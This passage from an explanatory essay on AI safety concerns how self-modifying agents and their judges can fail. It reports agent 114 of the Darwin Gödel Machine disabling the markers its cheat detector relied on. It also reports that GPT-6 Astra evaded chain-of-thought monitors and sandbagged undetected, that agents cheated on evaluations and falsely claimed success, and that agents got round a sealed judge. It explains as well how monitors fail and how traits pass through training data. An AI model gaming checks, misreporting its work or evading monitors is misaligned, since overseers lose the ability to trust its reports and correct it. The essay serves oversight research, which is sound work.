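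Comparing each version with both the original and its predecessor would reveal the drift. Another remedy is to require each update's gain to outweigh any permitted loss. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure gains on tasks the current agent failed, then subtract the measurement error and the largest change the rule allows on tasks where the agent succeeded. They prove that the remaining gains add up over a series of updates, again without assuming that the steps are independent.

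This caution also limits how far the agent can improve. Suppose an agent fails 5 per cent of its tasks, the rule allows an average change of 5 points on the others, and measurement error is 2 points. Once the agent's average reward reaches about 93 per cent, the rule cannot approve any more changes, because no possible gain would cover the losses it has to assume. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can approve further improvements. As the reward approaches its maximum, though, the remaining gains become smaller and may take more and more testing to confirm.

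### Why a reused test set stops working

All these guarantees assume that each change was chosen without using the results it is tested on. Reusing a test set breaks this assumption. Suppose 100 edits all leave an agent's true success rate at 50 per cent, and the gate runs each one on the same 1,000 tasks. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.6 points in either direction. If the edits' results are independent, the best of them will score about 54 per cent, and the gate will record a false improvement. Later edits that keep the lucky passes and add new ones can raise the score further without changing the true rate. This may partly explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot was smaller on the full benchmark.

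In a small example, Wu and colleagues trained three candidate image classifiers and chose the one that scored best on development images, where it beat the current version by 0.43 percentage points. On 25,000 new random draws from a separate pool, it did 0.016 points worse than the current version, so the gate rejected it.

Every accept or reject decision reveals something about the tasks, so keeping them secret doesn't solve the problem. Wei and colleagues add that correcting for the number of comparisons isn't enough either, because the correction doesn't cover candidates whose design depended on earlier results. They name two systems that reuse tasks this way. HarnessBank screens candidates on its training tasks before a separate final test, and Self-Harness checks for lost abilities on the same held-out tasks each time.

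With fresh tasks, the margin for error is easy to calculate. If a system makes at most K proposals in each of T rounds and tests them on m new tasks per round, Wei and colleagues accept a change only if its measured failure rate is lower than the current version's by more than

√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m),

where δ is now the chance of any error over the whole series. With two proposals a round, 1,000 tasks and δ at 5 per cent, the required margin is 8.6 percentage points for a single round and 14.6 for a series of 1,000. So a thousand times as many rounds do not even double the margin. Reducing it to 4.6 points takes 10,000 fresh tasks in every round, or 10 million altogether. The accepted changes will then be better on average, but some kinds of task may still have become worse.

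It takes less work to draw tasks at random from a large fixed pool after the candidate is final. Wu and colleagues prove that the result is valid even if some tasks have been used before, but only for that pool. Over many rounds, a system could still become good at the tasks in the pool without becoming good at the work its users bring. The method also works only if the system cannot alter the tasks or the scoring.

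Testing on fresh tasks works best against faults that appear often. Suppose an unsafe edit breaks a rule in at least 1 per cent of tasks, and a safe edit never breaks it. A gate that requires 1,375 clean runs on fresh tasks will accept an unsafe edit less than once in a million times and accept every safe one. That would satisfy Scrivens's budget over a million steps without anything like a ceiling of 87. If the edit breaks the rule in only 1 task in 100,000, the same assurance requires about 1.4 million clean runs for each proposal. An edit that breaks the rule only after a certain date would pass every run before that date.

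## Oversight that depends on a known architecture

Someone who reads an agent's reasoning might catch such a delayed fault before the date arrives, if the agent wrote down why it was putting a date in the code. This kind of inspection relies on the fourth assumption, that examiners know how the system is built. They can rely on a chain of thought only if they know that the model cannot do its long reasoning anywhere else, and they can interpret its internal activity only if they know where to look and what the numbers there mean. If a successor has a new architecture, examiners may not know either of these things.

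### Why long reasoning appears as text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce a token, the model sends its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, including those for earlier tokens, and nothing passes back down the stack. To build on a conclusion from the top layer, the model has to write it as a token and read that token on the next pass.

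Reasoning that needs more consecutive steps than one pass provides must therefore go through text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as a form of working memory. People can usually follow it because the model first learned language from human writing. But the architecture does not guarantee that they can, and a model could in principle use words with meanings that human readers would not recognize.

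In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much a model can do between readable tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can run without producing readable output. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

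For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, they calculate that the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's limit of 131,072 tokens, the logarithm is 17 and the bound is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it may carry out over 11 million steps in a row, but it has to produce a readable token at least once in every 11,662.

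Training cannot remove the need for extra steps on some problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives the example of deciding which points in a network are connected. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for networks of every size.

The argument covers only tasks that need long reasoning. Deleting a folder takes little thought, so a model can do it without writing down why. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the gravest risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, probably require long planning, but they treat this as an open question. Models often state their intentions even when they don't need to, and monitors have caught some of them that way, but further training can change this tendency.

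### Designs that reason without text

Coconut, a design that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, removes the need for text. In an ordinary transformer, the top layer produces a long list of numbers for each position. The model uses the list to choose one token, and only that token goes into the next pass. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe what models of the Coconut kind do instead:

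1. The model reads the question in the usual way.
2. A marker opens the reasoning stage. The model now feeds the top layer's numbers straight back in at the bottom, without choosing a token.
3. It repeats this for a set number of rounds.
4. Another marker closes the stage, and the model writes its answer as text.

Each round adds a full pass through the layers but produces no readable text. If a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B reasoned this way for 1,000 rounds, it would take 11 million consecutive steps without producing a readable token.

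Recurrent depth adds steps within a single pass. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model that can send its data through the same block of layers any number of times before it writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times, so the data pass through eight layers, as they would in an ordinary eight-layer model. A few loops therefore hide no more computation than extra layers would, but a model that could loop thousands of times might finish a long plan before it wrote a word.

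Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare several designs by how their opaque depth grows:

| Design | What the longest unreadable chain grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | The number of layers, and very slowly the length of the text |
| Model with recurrent layers, which pass a state from token to token | The number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Coconut-style reasoning | The number of rounds, each of which adds a full pass |
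| Memory that stores internal states | No fixed limit |

The last row matters most for agents that modify themselves. An examiner can read what an agent carries into later tasks if it saves notes in ordinary language, but if it saves internal states, any amount of unreadable computation may have gone into producing them.

Korbak and colleagues call readability fragile because a new architecture is only one way to lose it. Training that rewards only correct answers can let the wording of the reasoning drift away from normal language. Penalizing long or unwelcome reasoning can teach a model to leave things out. Training the final answers to please people can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. An agent that edits its own training procedure could cause any of these effects through code with no explicit reference to readability, such as a length penalty added to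 save money.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's new model would reveal less of its thinking. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, part of the architecture uses recurrent depth, which can make a model cheaper to run. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as quoted by Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

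Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says that this calmed the worst fears but that the design is still a step towards more opaque reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed events up to October in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* and found no confirmation that any frontier model uses latent reasoning. They add that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports about Astra, which still writes a chain of thought. Astra most likely does somewhat more work between tokens than its predecessors but does not reason the way Coconut does.

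*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that the depth a transformer needs for the network problem grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Doubling the depth could therefore take a model from networks of 100 points to networks of 10,000. This result is about what transformers can compute, and Astra may not have learned to use its extra depth so well.

Tests of what Astra can do without writing any reasoning are more direct. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* informally estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time under this restriction. Astra's figure was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions tests by the UK AI Security Institute that suggest a roughly tenfold increase. These results don't show that recurrent depth is the cause,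 because better training could have the same effect. But they make Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 less reassuring, since Astra can do more than GPT-4 without written reasoning despite having similar depth.

OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought. It compared monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that even the monitor that sees both does significantly worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

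In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that read only that reasoning. It could also deliberately underperform without being detected when testers asked it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little or no written reasoning, but Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. They are evidence of what Astra can do, but provide little evidence of how often it would do it.

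Architecture may not be the main reason for the decline in monitorability. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent for controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that this ability grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the difference between models. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Examiners therefore need to measure monitorability again even when a successor keeps the old architecture.

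### Monitoring without readable reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues tested how much monitoring is still possible when a model no longer reasons in text. They used versions of the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that reasoned in text, reasoned in internal states or answered directly. One version that reasoned in internal states, CODI, was trained to match a text-reasoning model's internal state just before the answer. Another, SIM-CoT, also had a decoder that learned to turn each internal state into a written step.

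The researchers asked a model each question twice, once with a hint at the answer and once without. They counted the model as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the hint had changed the answer. All the hints were correct, because if a model had followed a wrong hint, the monitor could usually have told from the answer alone.

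The table shows results for a probe, a small classifier that read the models' internal activity as they answered. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe was trained on one collection of problems, and the "new" problems came from another.

| How the model reasoned | Arithmetic | New arithmetic | Common-sense questions | New common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
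| In text | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| In internal states (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| In internal states (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Answered directly | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The probe worked almost as well for latent reasoning as for text on arithmetic, but on common-sense questions it transferred badly to new problems for both latent models, and was close to chance for SIM-CoT. The decoder also failed on these questions, producing an uninformative phrase beginning "People" whatever the internal state.

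Reading the text helped mainly when the text contradicted the answer. In 79 per cent of the arithmetic cases where the model relied on the hint, its answer did not match the last calculation it had written, compared with 4 per cent of other cases. On common-sense questions, the model could write a plausible reason for any answer it gave, and a monitor trained on the text scored only 0.68.

This is good evidence that monitoring can still work when a model's reasoning is latent. But the model was small, its reasoning was only a few lines long, and the researchers had trained it to rely on hints. They also knew what they were looking for and could label each example by removing the hint. Researchers can't label examples of a kind of misconduct they haven't thought of, but a person reading a chain of thought may still notice it.

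### What readable reasoning doesn't establish

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) separate claims that people often treat as the same. Reasoning is visible if an overseer can see it, and faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor detects it better than a simple baseline does. They add localizability, which means researchers can find a compact part of the model that causes the behaviour.

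In their first case study, language models looked for security flaws in code. In one model, DeepSeek-14B, a probe linked a pattern of internal activity to identifying a flaw. When the researchers removed this pattern, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. The result is only borderline statistically significant, but it suggests that the written step was connected to how the model reached its answer.

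A jury of three language models failed to judge the analyses reliably, even though it was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference solution. It graded DeepSeek-14B's analyses correctly 42 per cent of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53 per cent of the time. Across the analyses produced by all three models in the study, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. It accepted one analysis's claim that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. The flaw did not exist, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

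The second case study concerned hints from a supposed authority. The monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. Seven methods of analysing the model's internals failed to find a compact cause. The monitor's success in this case was not evidence that the reasoning was faithful, or even that reading it had helped.

Both studies are small, but they give good reason not to accept a successor just because its reasoning remains legible, since the monitor may fail to interpret it correctly.

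### Refitting probes and sparse autoencoders

Tools that inspect a model's internals depend on its structure more closely than a reader of text does. The simplest kind of probe calculates a score

s = w · h + b,

where h is the list of numbers at one layer, and researchers choose w and b to fit labelled examples. These weights make sense only for the model and layer that supplied the examples. Suppose a developer swaps the third and seventh numbers throughout a model and rearranges its weights to match. The model behaves exactly as before, but the old probe now applies the wrong weight to each of the two numbers. A behavioural test that finds no difference between two versions therefore cannot show that a probe still works.

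A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It learns to rebuild h from a few features out of a very large set:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any one piece of text. Researchers name each feature, for example "file permissions", after reading the texts that activate it. For a new model, they have to fit the directions again or show that the old ones still work, and then check the names. If an autoencoder no longer suits the model, its reconstruction gets worse, which gives some warning, but a probe gives none because it produces a score for any input.

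Fine-tuning may change a model little enough for the old tool to remain useful. Connor Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders fitted to a base model usually worked on its chat version, though a small Gemma model was an exception. The old tool is less likely to work on a model trained from scratch. If the new model's layers have a different width, the tool won't run, and even if the width is the same, the new model's activations may not represent the same things.

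Interpretability methods can still work when the architecture changes. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried several methods designed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures, and most of the methods worked. This supports fitting a new probe to a new architecture, but not reusing the old one. In a model with recurrent depth, the same layer runs several times for each token, so whoever fits the probe also has to choose which pass to use. A probe fitted to one pass may fail on another.

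Editing only the scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so the meaning of h stays the same. But it may put the model in situations unlike the probe's training examples. The drop in scores on new common-sense questions shows that this alone can make a probe unreliable.

### What a search for performance selects

An automated architecture search, like the one ASI-Arch ran on small models, keeps the designs that score best. If the score measures only performance, the search will keep readable reasoning only where it improves performance. Ferreira and colleagues reported that, on common-sense questions, the version that reasoned in text got 62.9 per cent right, compared with 68.3 for the version that answered directly and 66.4 for CODI. A search rewarded for accuracy on these questions would drop the written reasoning.

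Text reasoning still scored highest on arithmetic, at 61.9 per cent, about six points ahead of the latent versions. A search that also counted running costs might still select a latent version, because latent reasoning takes far fewer steps. The rapidly rising cost of long written reasoning motivated *ChainGPT*, a latent-reasoning design. Commercial developers have the same incentive, and Mint's *Caution* argues that OpenAI has already decided the advantage is worth pursuing.

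Adding a readability score to the reward might not solve the problem. Ferreira and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained against a monitor learned to obscure their reasoning, and others in which models learned to evade probes. A search could likewise find designs whose text scores well but reveals little. A limit on the structure itself is harder to get around.

### Making readability a requirement

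Opaque serial depth offers one way to set such a limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published a program that calculates an upper bound on this depth for any neural network. A developer could run it on each proposed design and reject any whose bound exceeds a chosen figure. Because the program never underestimates the depth, it would be a sound verifier of that limit. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* also calls for tracking a version of this measure.

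The calculation depends on which outputs people decide to count as readable. A model that gave ordinary words private meanings would pass without revealing anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those outputs alone.

Disclosure is a milder proposal. Davies and Bearman want developers to report five things about their models:

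- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the architecture;
- how readable the reasoning is;
- how faithful it is;
- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses;
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five items, but at least one of them has reported each item. This makes the proposal look practical. Korbak and colleagues similarly recommend that developers consider monitorability when choosing an architecture and, if they choose one without readable reasoning, explain why in the model's published documentation.

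The need for secrecy is a reasonable objection to full openness. Competitors could train their own models on the raw reasoning, and Anthropic has said that sharing details of architectures carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Davies and Bearman would therefore restrict access to qualified evaluators. This seems to resolve the problem of disclosure, but it does not address the drawbacks of limiting design.

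That cost falls on the first developer to accept the limit. A developer that keeps its models readable may have to charge more than a rival that doesn't. Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Davies and Bearman hope that shared reporting would assure each company that the others are bearing the cost too. But they concede that reputational pressure may not be enough, since OpenAI published Astra's poor results and released the model anyway.

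Others doubt that a model's chain of thought reveals enough to justify what developers would give up to preserve it. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that a firm commitment to preserving today's chain of thought could rule out better safety methods, such as training a model's reasoning steps directly. OpenAI says that a monitor can often flag highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning, because the actions are incriminating enough.

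The case for keeping the text is strongest where a model's actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly at safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it was unable to do better or held back. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways to work out what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. A limit on architecture is easiest to justify for systems that do safety research, provided the developer also shows that its monitors catch more with the text than without it.

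## When AI helps build the tests that judge AI

The monitor that reads a model's reasoning is often another language model from the same developer, and sometimes a copy of the same model. This weakens the fifth assumption, that the judge is independent of the system it judges. Independence can fail in three ways. A system may be able to alter its own test or the records the test uses. The judge may share the system's flaws because both come from the same model or data. Or an earlier version of the system may have produced the tools people used to build the judge.

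Developers accept these risks partly because people cannot write tests fast enough. *Veritas* (2026) describes letting a coding agent write the verifier as the most straightforward way to scale, but explains why this is hard. An agent can check ordinary code by running tests on it, but it cannot check a new verifier in a similar way because the attempts the verifier will judge do not exist yet. The task description may also omit requirements, such as a company policy that the agent ask for confirmation before issuing a refund and send a report afterwards.

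### An agent that removed the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents based on their test scores, produced a clear case of a system altering its own test. Zhang and colleagues were using it to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that ran its agents. When given very long input, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without using any tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although none had run.

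To detect this, the team had the agent's code put special markers on its record of every real tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. Each agent attempted three coding tasks and could score 2 points on each, one for avoiding fabricated calls and one for using tools every time the program called the model.

Over 150 cycles, agent 96 reached an average score of 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had tried several remedies, such as deleting a supposed tool result when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had not solved the problem. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, its code no longer wrote them, so the detector found nothing.

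A search that keeps high-scoring changes will also keep one that raises the score by stopping the detector from working, even if nothing in the system intends to deceive. The comment beside the new code describes a "structured format instead of text markers", which a reviewer could easily take for tidying up. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see the checking functions. They had hidden the functions in this case, but the agent could still cheat because its code wrote the records that the functions read.

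*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* distinguishes tampering with an evaluator from tampering with its inputs. A robot could edit the program that checks its grasp, or it could move the camera so that a slipping object is out of view. Write-protecting the program prevents the robot from editing it but not from moving the camera.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A judge can be out of the system's reach and still have the same flaws. Suppose a company's current model writes the examples for training a judge, and people remove every example that looks wrong. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this may not remove everything the model passes on. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, using an experiment with four steps:

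1. Researchers give a model a trait, for example with a prompt telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The researchers discard any output that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

With GPT-4.1 nano, the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher had become generally harmful after training on insecure code, its student gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

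A short calculation shows why it matters that the student and teacher start from the same model. Let d be the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's outputs on number lists respond to small changes in its weights. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

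s = η JᵀJd,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. How far this moves the student in the teacher's direction depends on

d · s = η |Jd|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the training data are about, the step cannot take the student in the opposite direction to the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. The result covers a single small step, so it does not predict how much of a trait the student will acquire, and it does not apply to a student that starts from different weights.

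They found little transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the teacher and student must share their initial weights, and notes that shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between models with different initial weights and training data. Transfer occurred in both directions between two Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which can't have shared initial weights because they differ in size.

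Transfer therefore doesn't seem to require a shared starting point, though one helps. Those experiments used small models and tested whether transfer occurs, not whether it is large. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to directions in a model's internal activity, and finds that a direction taken from one model explains text from another model less well.

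Replications have also had mixed results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect, but found it nearly absent in one of three models and stronger for some traits than others. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of all of them. If so, the effect would still matter for judges trained with LoRA. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used LoRA and found that a skill can pass from teacher to student, as traits do. The student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions.

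None of these experiments trained a judge. They show a way that a model's flaws could reach its judge, but not that this happens often. A judge can also share a model's flaws without any hidden signal. If the judge is a copy of the model, it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

### A verifier that later sessions inherited

The clearest example of a faulty tool outlasting the session in which it was made comes from robotics. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write control programs for robots and save useful code in a library for later tasks. In one part of the study, the agents practised in simulation and had to judge for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded.

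In one run, the agent built a success verifier, calibrated it on 16 episodes and saved it. Later sessions inherited the verifier. It marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91 per cent of them had failed. The run finished with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, against 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two comparable runs without the verifier. With only three runs, some of that gap may have other causes.

Even a reasonably accurate verifier can produce such a figure when successes are rare. Suppose that 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, and that a verifier passes every success and 10 per cent of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 10 successes and 99 failures, so 91 per cent of its passes are wrong. An agent that rarely succeeds therefore needs a much stricter verifier than one that usually does, and 16 episodes are far too few to show that a verifier is strict enough.

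*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains how an error in one verifier can spread. The verifier may select training examples, rank competing programs, supply the reward for further training, and allow or block a robot's actions. An error can affect all four uses, and each time it looks like a correct result.

Developers would lose a lot by discarding everything earlier versions made. On the hardest group of tasks in SEAR, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9 per cent of the time without a library, 42.4 per cent with its own library, and 60.6 per cent with another model's. It is more practical to record which inherited tools help judge success and to retest those tools.

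### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers have known a version of this problem for decades. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer can run. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could carry a hidden change from one version to the next:

1. Someone alters the compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it translates the program that checks passwords.
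2. They also make it add both alterations whenever it translates a compiler.
3. They build this compiler and then restore the original, clean source code.

Every compiler built with the altered one contains both alterations, but reading the source code would not reveal them because neither appears there. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contaminated benchmarks can have a comparable lasting effect on self-modifying coding agents.

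David Wheeler's reply, which he set out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), uses a second compiler of different origin. Suppose that compiler A is supposed to come from source code S, and that people built it by using A to translate S. An examiner who has an unrelated compiler, T, can check this as follows:

1. Use T to translate S. The result, X, has different machine code from A, but should behave exactly as S describes.
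2. Use X to translate S again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is clean, A and X both do what S describes, so they must give the same output when they translate S, and Y is identical to A. If A contains a hidden alteration that reproduces itself, Y will not match unless T contains the same alteration. T can be slow and have other faults, as long as it translates S correctly. The method also needs compilers that always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler proved that it works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on several compilers, including one with a deliberate alteration. A match shows that A corresponds to S, but someone still has to read S to judge whether it is safe.

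Thompson's worry applies fairly well to trained models. A judge's weights are like machine code and its training data like source code, so a model that writes or filters those data has some of the compiler's influence. In subliminal learning, for example, people could read all the data and still miss what the data transmit.

Wheeler's method works much less well for AI judges, because training data do not define exactly how a model must behave. Two judges trained with the help of different models will give different answers on some cases even if neither has a hidden flaw. Their weights would never match, so comparing them would not show whether either judge has one.

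Two weaker checks remain. A developer can repeat a training run with every source of randomness fixed, which confirms that the weights came from the stated data and code, but the second run will also reproduce anything hidden in the data. A developer can also train a second judge on data from an unrelated model and investigate the cases where the two judges disagree. This can expose a flaw that only one judge has, but when they agree, both may be wrong. A judge made of ordinary code is easier to check, because people can read it and Wheeler's method can still establish whether its compiler matches the compiler's source code.

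### Automated alignment researchers

Despite these risks, AI systems can do useful safety research when people choose the tests and keep them separate. The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The automated researchers, which were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and complying with prompts designed to bypass refusals.

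Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the model and shared the result with the other agents.

The evaluator used three to five safety benchmarks for each fault. On each one, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

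c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. For example, a method that achieved 80 per cent of the possible improvement on one benchmark and none on another would have an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of 0. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the data for one additional benchmark.

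On that hidden benchmark, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. With their best method, the agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults the researchers worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods.

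A search of the records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In other cases, agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of these became a reported method. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so the count may omit kinds of cheating that this model doesn't recognize. The agents also weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues warn that a system more intent on reward could manipulate the evaluation.

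A smaller study came closer to having an AI system align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise this score, which came from an automated audit, so this is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden benchmark.

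Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that existing tests can measure. Those tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. The team did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. An agent has no measure to work towards if a fault is too new or too rare to have a test.

### Remedies and the losses they address

The usual remedies protect against different losses of independence, so a developer who adopts only one may leave the others untouched.

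| Remedy | System alters its test | Judge shares its flaws | Judge relies on inherited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proposer and judge | Helps if the proposer cannot alter what the judge reads | Helps little if both are the same model | Does not help if both use the same tools |
| Evaluator that the candidate cannot write to | Prevents it if the records are protected too | Does not help | Prevents new faults but keeps old ones |
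| Judges of different origin | Do not help if all read the same altered record | Help as far as their errors differ | Help if their tools also differ |
| People audit a random sample | Detects it if they see the original evidence | Detects flaws that people can recognize | Detects errors that are common enough |

Separating the agent that does a task from the judge of its success can help even when the judge has no extra evidence. *RUIBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that operate robots, found that Claude Code claimed success in 82.1 per cent of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9 per cent. The researchers gave a fresh judge only the final images the agents had already received. It recognized 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's.

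Some systems build this separation into how they accept changes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes ASPIRE, which adds a repair to its shared library only after a fresh agent has reproduced the success. In *Learning to Compose* (2026), the agent that proposes changes sees only the results of development tasks. A candidate that passes the numerical threshold must also undergo a review of its new successes and failures.

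SEAR used a sealed judge to score the final programs in simulation. The judge froze each program, ran it from starting positions the agent had never seen, and ignored the agent's claims of success. Agents still found ways around the seal, such as reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-modifying system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. To stop agent 114, that part would also have needed to keep its own record of tool calls.

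An evaluator that nobody can change will eventually become outdated, so people need a safe way to revise it. Pu and colleagues propose running the old and new evaluators on the same frozen candidates and comparing both with a protected reference. This shows which decisions would change, and whether the changes agree with independent evidence. The comparison would be circular if the reference came from the new evaluator's own judgements.

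Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 10 per cent of faults independently will both miss only 1 per cent, but the second judge adds nothing if they always miss the same faults. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, or from each other's outputs, so having different makers is weak evidence that their mistakes are independent. Examiners can measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both judges miss.

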